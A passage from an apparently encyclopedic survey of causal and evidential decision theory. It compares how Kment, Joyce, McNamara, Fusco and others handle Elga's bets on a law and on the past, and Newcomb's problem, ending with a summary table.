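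But each act could lead to winning or losing without breaking a law. Kment argues that the rule therefore sets no outcome aside and recommends keeping her hand down. Setting aside combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses doesn't help. If H is as likely as not, keeping her hand down still scores higher, at 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57, compared with about 0.43 for raising it. The rule also doesn't help with the bet on the law, for which Sandgren and Williamson rely on their separate proposals about impossible worlds or the meaning of "actual".

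### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment's own rule handles both bets. To evaluate an act, you assume that it is compatible with every fact that does not causally depend on your decision, including the past and the laws, and then ask what would happen if you performed it.

If you are certain that these facts settle what you will do, an act is compatible with them only if you actually perform it. Assuming that it is compatible then amounts to assuming that you perform it, so the rule agrees with evidential decision theory. If you are certain that they leave every option open, the assumption adds nothing and the rule agrees with causal decision theory. In between, the value of an act is an average:

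U(A) = q × (evidential value of A) + (1 − q) × (causal value of A)

Here q is the probability that facts beyond your influence settle your choice, given that they allow A. The evidential value is calculated on the assumption that they settle it, and the causal value on the assumption that they don't.

In Ahmed's bet, Alice gains $1 by raising her hand and loses $1 by keeping it down. In Elga's pair, suppose she has the credences used above and both acts are open to her if L is false. To evaluate affirming L, she rules out the case in which L holds and makes her deny it, which has probability 0.45. Affirming then scores 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, and denying scores 0.18. In the past bet, the same method gives about $909,000 for raising her hand and $92,000 for keeping it down.

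The rule doesn't always favour affirming a law that is probably true. Kment imagines three blackboards, exactly one of which carries a true message:

- With a probability of 0.6, L is true and determines that you will deny it.
- With a probability of 0.1, L is true and determines that you will affirm it.
- With a probability of 0.3, L is false and your choice is a matter of chance, with one chance in seven that you affirm L.

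You are 70 per cent sure of L. To evaluate affirming it, you leave out the first possibility, and the probability that L is true is then 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or a quarter. To evaluate denying it, you leave out the second, and the probability that L is false is then 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or a third. So you should deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it will disappoint anyone who thought it obvious that you should bet on whatever is more likely to be true. Evidential decision theory still recommends affirming L, because L is 70 per cent likely given that you affirm it.

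The larger objection concerns Newcomb's problem itself. Kment's rule implies that you should take one box if you are certain that the past and the laws settle your choice. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and you think the million is as likely to be there as not. As long as you think your choice is a matter of chance, even if one option has a chance of 0.9999, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Once you become certain of determinism, the values change abruptly to $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Kment replies that this is unsurprising, because what you should assume about the box changes just as abruptly. This explains the change, but a causal decision theorist may still doubt that a belief in determinism should decide how many boxes to take.

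### Giving up the bet on the law

A causal decision theorist could instead keep the dominant option and accept that Alice may deny L. Elga describes two ways to defend this. Adam Bales has some sympathy with the idea that, if laws only summarise what happens, our acts can causally influence which laws hold. Christopher Hitchcock's version of decision theory is concerned with what depends counterfactually on an act, whether or not the act causes it. On the miracle view, whether L is true depends counterfactually on Alice's act.

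Neither defence makes the advice to deny L any easier to follow.

### Whether Alice has a decision to make

James Joyce argues that the dominance argument does not apply to bets like these. If the past and the laws settle what Alice does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. Joyce thinks some choices remain even under determinism. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider only whether it will rain, which leaves both acts open. In the past bet, however, Alice's payoffs depend on the same facts that settle her act.

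Another of Elga's arguments gives this reply some support. Causal decision theorists usually want to hold fixed whatever an agent can't influence, which here includes both H and L. If supposing either act left Alice's credences in both unchanged, then a + b and d would both equal her credence in H, and a and e would both equal her credence in L. Since d + e + f = 1, 2a + b + f would also equal 1, so her credence in L could be at most one half. But she thinks L is more likely than not. One could conclude that she has no genuine decision to make, or that suppositional theories are wrong.

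Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such cases still seem to need advice. In one of their examples, there are three possible pasts, each of which determines what the agent does. The first two lead to act A, which loses 100 in the first and gains 200 in the second. The third leads to act B, which gains 100 in that past. Barbara is nearly certain of the first past, and Ian of the second. It seems that Ian should do A and Barbara should not, but if neither has a decision to make, we have no advice to give them.

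In another of their examples, there are three acts, and each possible past rules out just one. The first act pays 100 in the past that rules it out and nothing otherwise. Each of the other acts pays 10 in a past that allows it. The agent can choose between two acts whatever the past was, so Joyce's reply doesn't apply, and it would be absurd to choose the first act for the 100.

Kment reads Joyce as advising Alice to consider only the possibility that L is false, since she has no real choice if it is true. On this advice, she should keep her hand down in the past bet. Schwarz notes that Joyce also ends up defending the denial of L in the other bet. Kment replies to Joyce with a bet on determinism itself. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A bet against it costs $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone who is almost certain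 of determinism but considers only the possibility that it is false would bet against it to gain a dollar.

### Using more than one rule

Elga's proof doesn't apply to someone who supposes acts in different ways in different decisions. Alice could hold the law fixed when betting on the law and the past fixed when betting on the past. Elga thinks this approach is worth exploring, but a theory based on it would have to specify which rule applies to each decision, including decisions that combine the two bets.

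McNamara develops an account of this kind in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. When we evaluate a counterfactual, we hold fixed the answer to whatever question is salient in the context. In a decision, the question must have three features: the agent's choice doesn't causally influence the answer, every answer is compatible with every option, and each answer together with an option settles the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so the agent should take both boxes. She can't use Ferejohn's question of whether the prediction is correct, because her choice influences the answer. In the bet on the law, the question is whether L is true, so Alice should affirm it.

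The past bet raises two questions: whether H is true, and whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. The answer to either question determines the outcome of each act. This holds for the second question because, if L is true, Alice wins $1 by raising her hand and loses $1 by keeping it down. She can't hold both answers fixed, because together they may rule out one of her acts. McNamara proposes that in such a conflict she should hold neither fixed. The probability that an outcome would result from an act then equals its probability given the act, so the proposal agrees with evidential decision theory that Alice should raise her hand.

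This account uses a single formula and explains why the past bet differs from Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't give both answers that Elga's causal decision theorist wanted, since it doesn't recommend the dominant option in the past bet. It also relies on the proposal that competing questions cancel out. Someone who shares Schwarz's intuition could answer that the question about H should take priority, because Alice's payoffs are stated in terms of H.

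In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) tries to keep both answers by rejecting the assumption that Alice's credences are the same in the two bets. Fusco treats L as a kind of predictor. Alice can be confident that L is true without knowing what it predicts, because she doesn't know the exact state of the world in the past. As she leans towards raising her hand, she gains evidence that L predicted it, and so that H is true. Fusco adopts a version of causal decision theory from Brian Skyrms in which an agent's credences change in this way while she deliberates. Alice may therefore have different credences by the time she decides in each bet, so the proof can no longer use a single set of probabilities for both.

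On the miracle view, denying L scores higher however strongly Alice expects to affirm it, so a change in her credences would not be enough. Fusco also requires that when an agent is certain her acts don't influence a state, supposing an act leaves her credence in that state unchanged. This requirement favours affirming L when applied to L, but keeping her hand down when applied to H.

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which is not suppositional, also allows both answers, but Elga and Kment point to apparent counterexamples to it. Schwarz suspects there may be no fact about what Alice should do in either bet, because supposing an act may be undefined when the payoffs depend on claims like H and L.

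The positions compare as follows when Alice is very confident of L and, in Elga's version of the past bet, M is much larger than T:

| Position | Bet on the law | Bet on the past | Ordinary Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard and Harper's formula with the miracle view | Deny L | Keep hand down | Take both boxes |
| The same formula with the law-preserving view | Affirm L | Raise hand | Take both boxes |
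| Evidential decision theory | Affirm L | Raise hand | Take one box |
| Joyce | Deny L, if there is a decision at all | Keep hand down, if there is a decision at all | Take both boxes |
| Sandgren and Williamson | Affirm L, using a separate proposal | Raise hand if certain of L, otherwise left open | Take both boxes |
| Kment | Usually affirm L | Raise hand | Take both boxes if sure that the past and the laws leave the choice open, one if sure that they settle it |
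| McNamara | Affirm L | Raise hand | Take both boxes |
| Fusco | Affirm L | Keep hand down | Take both boxes |
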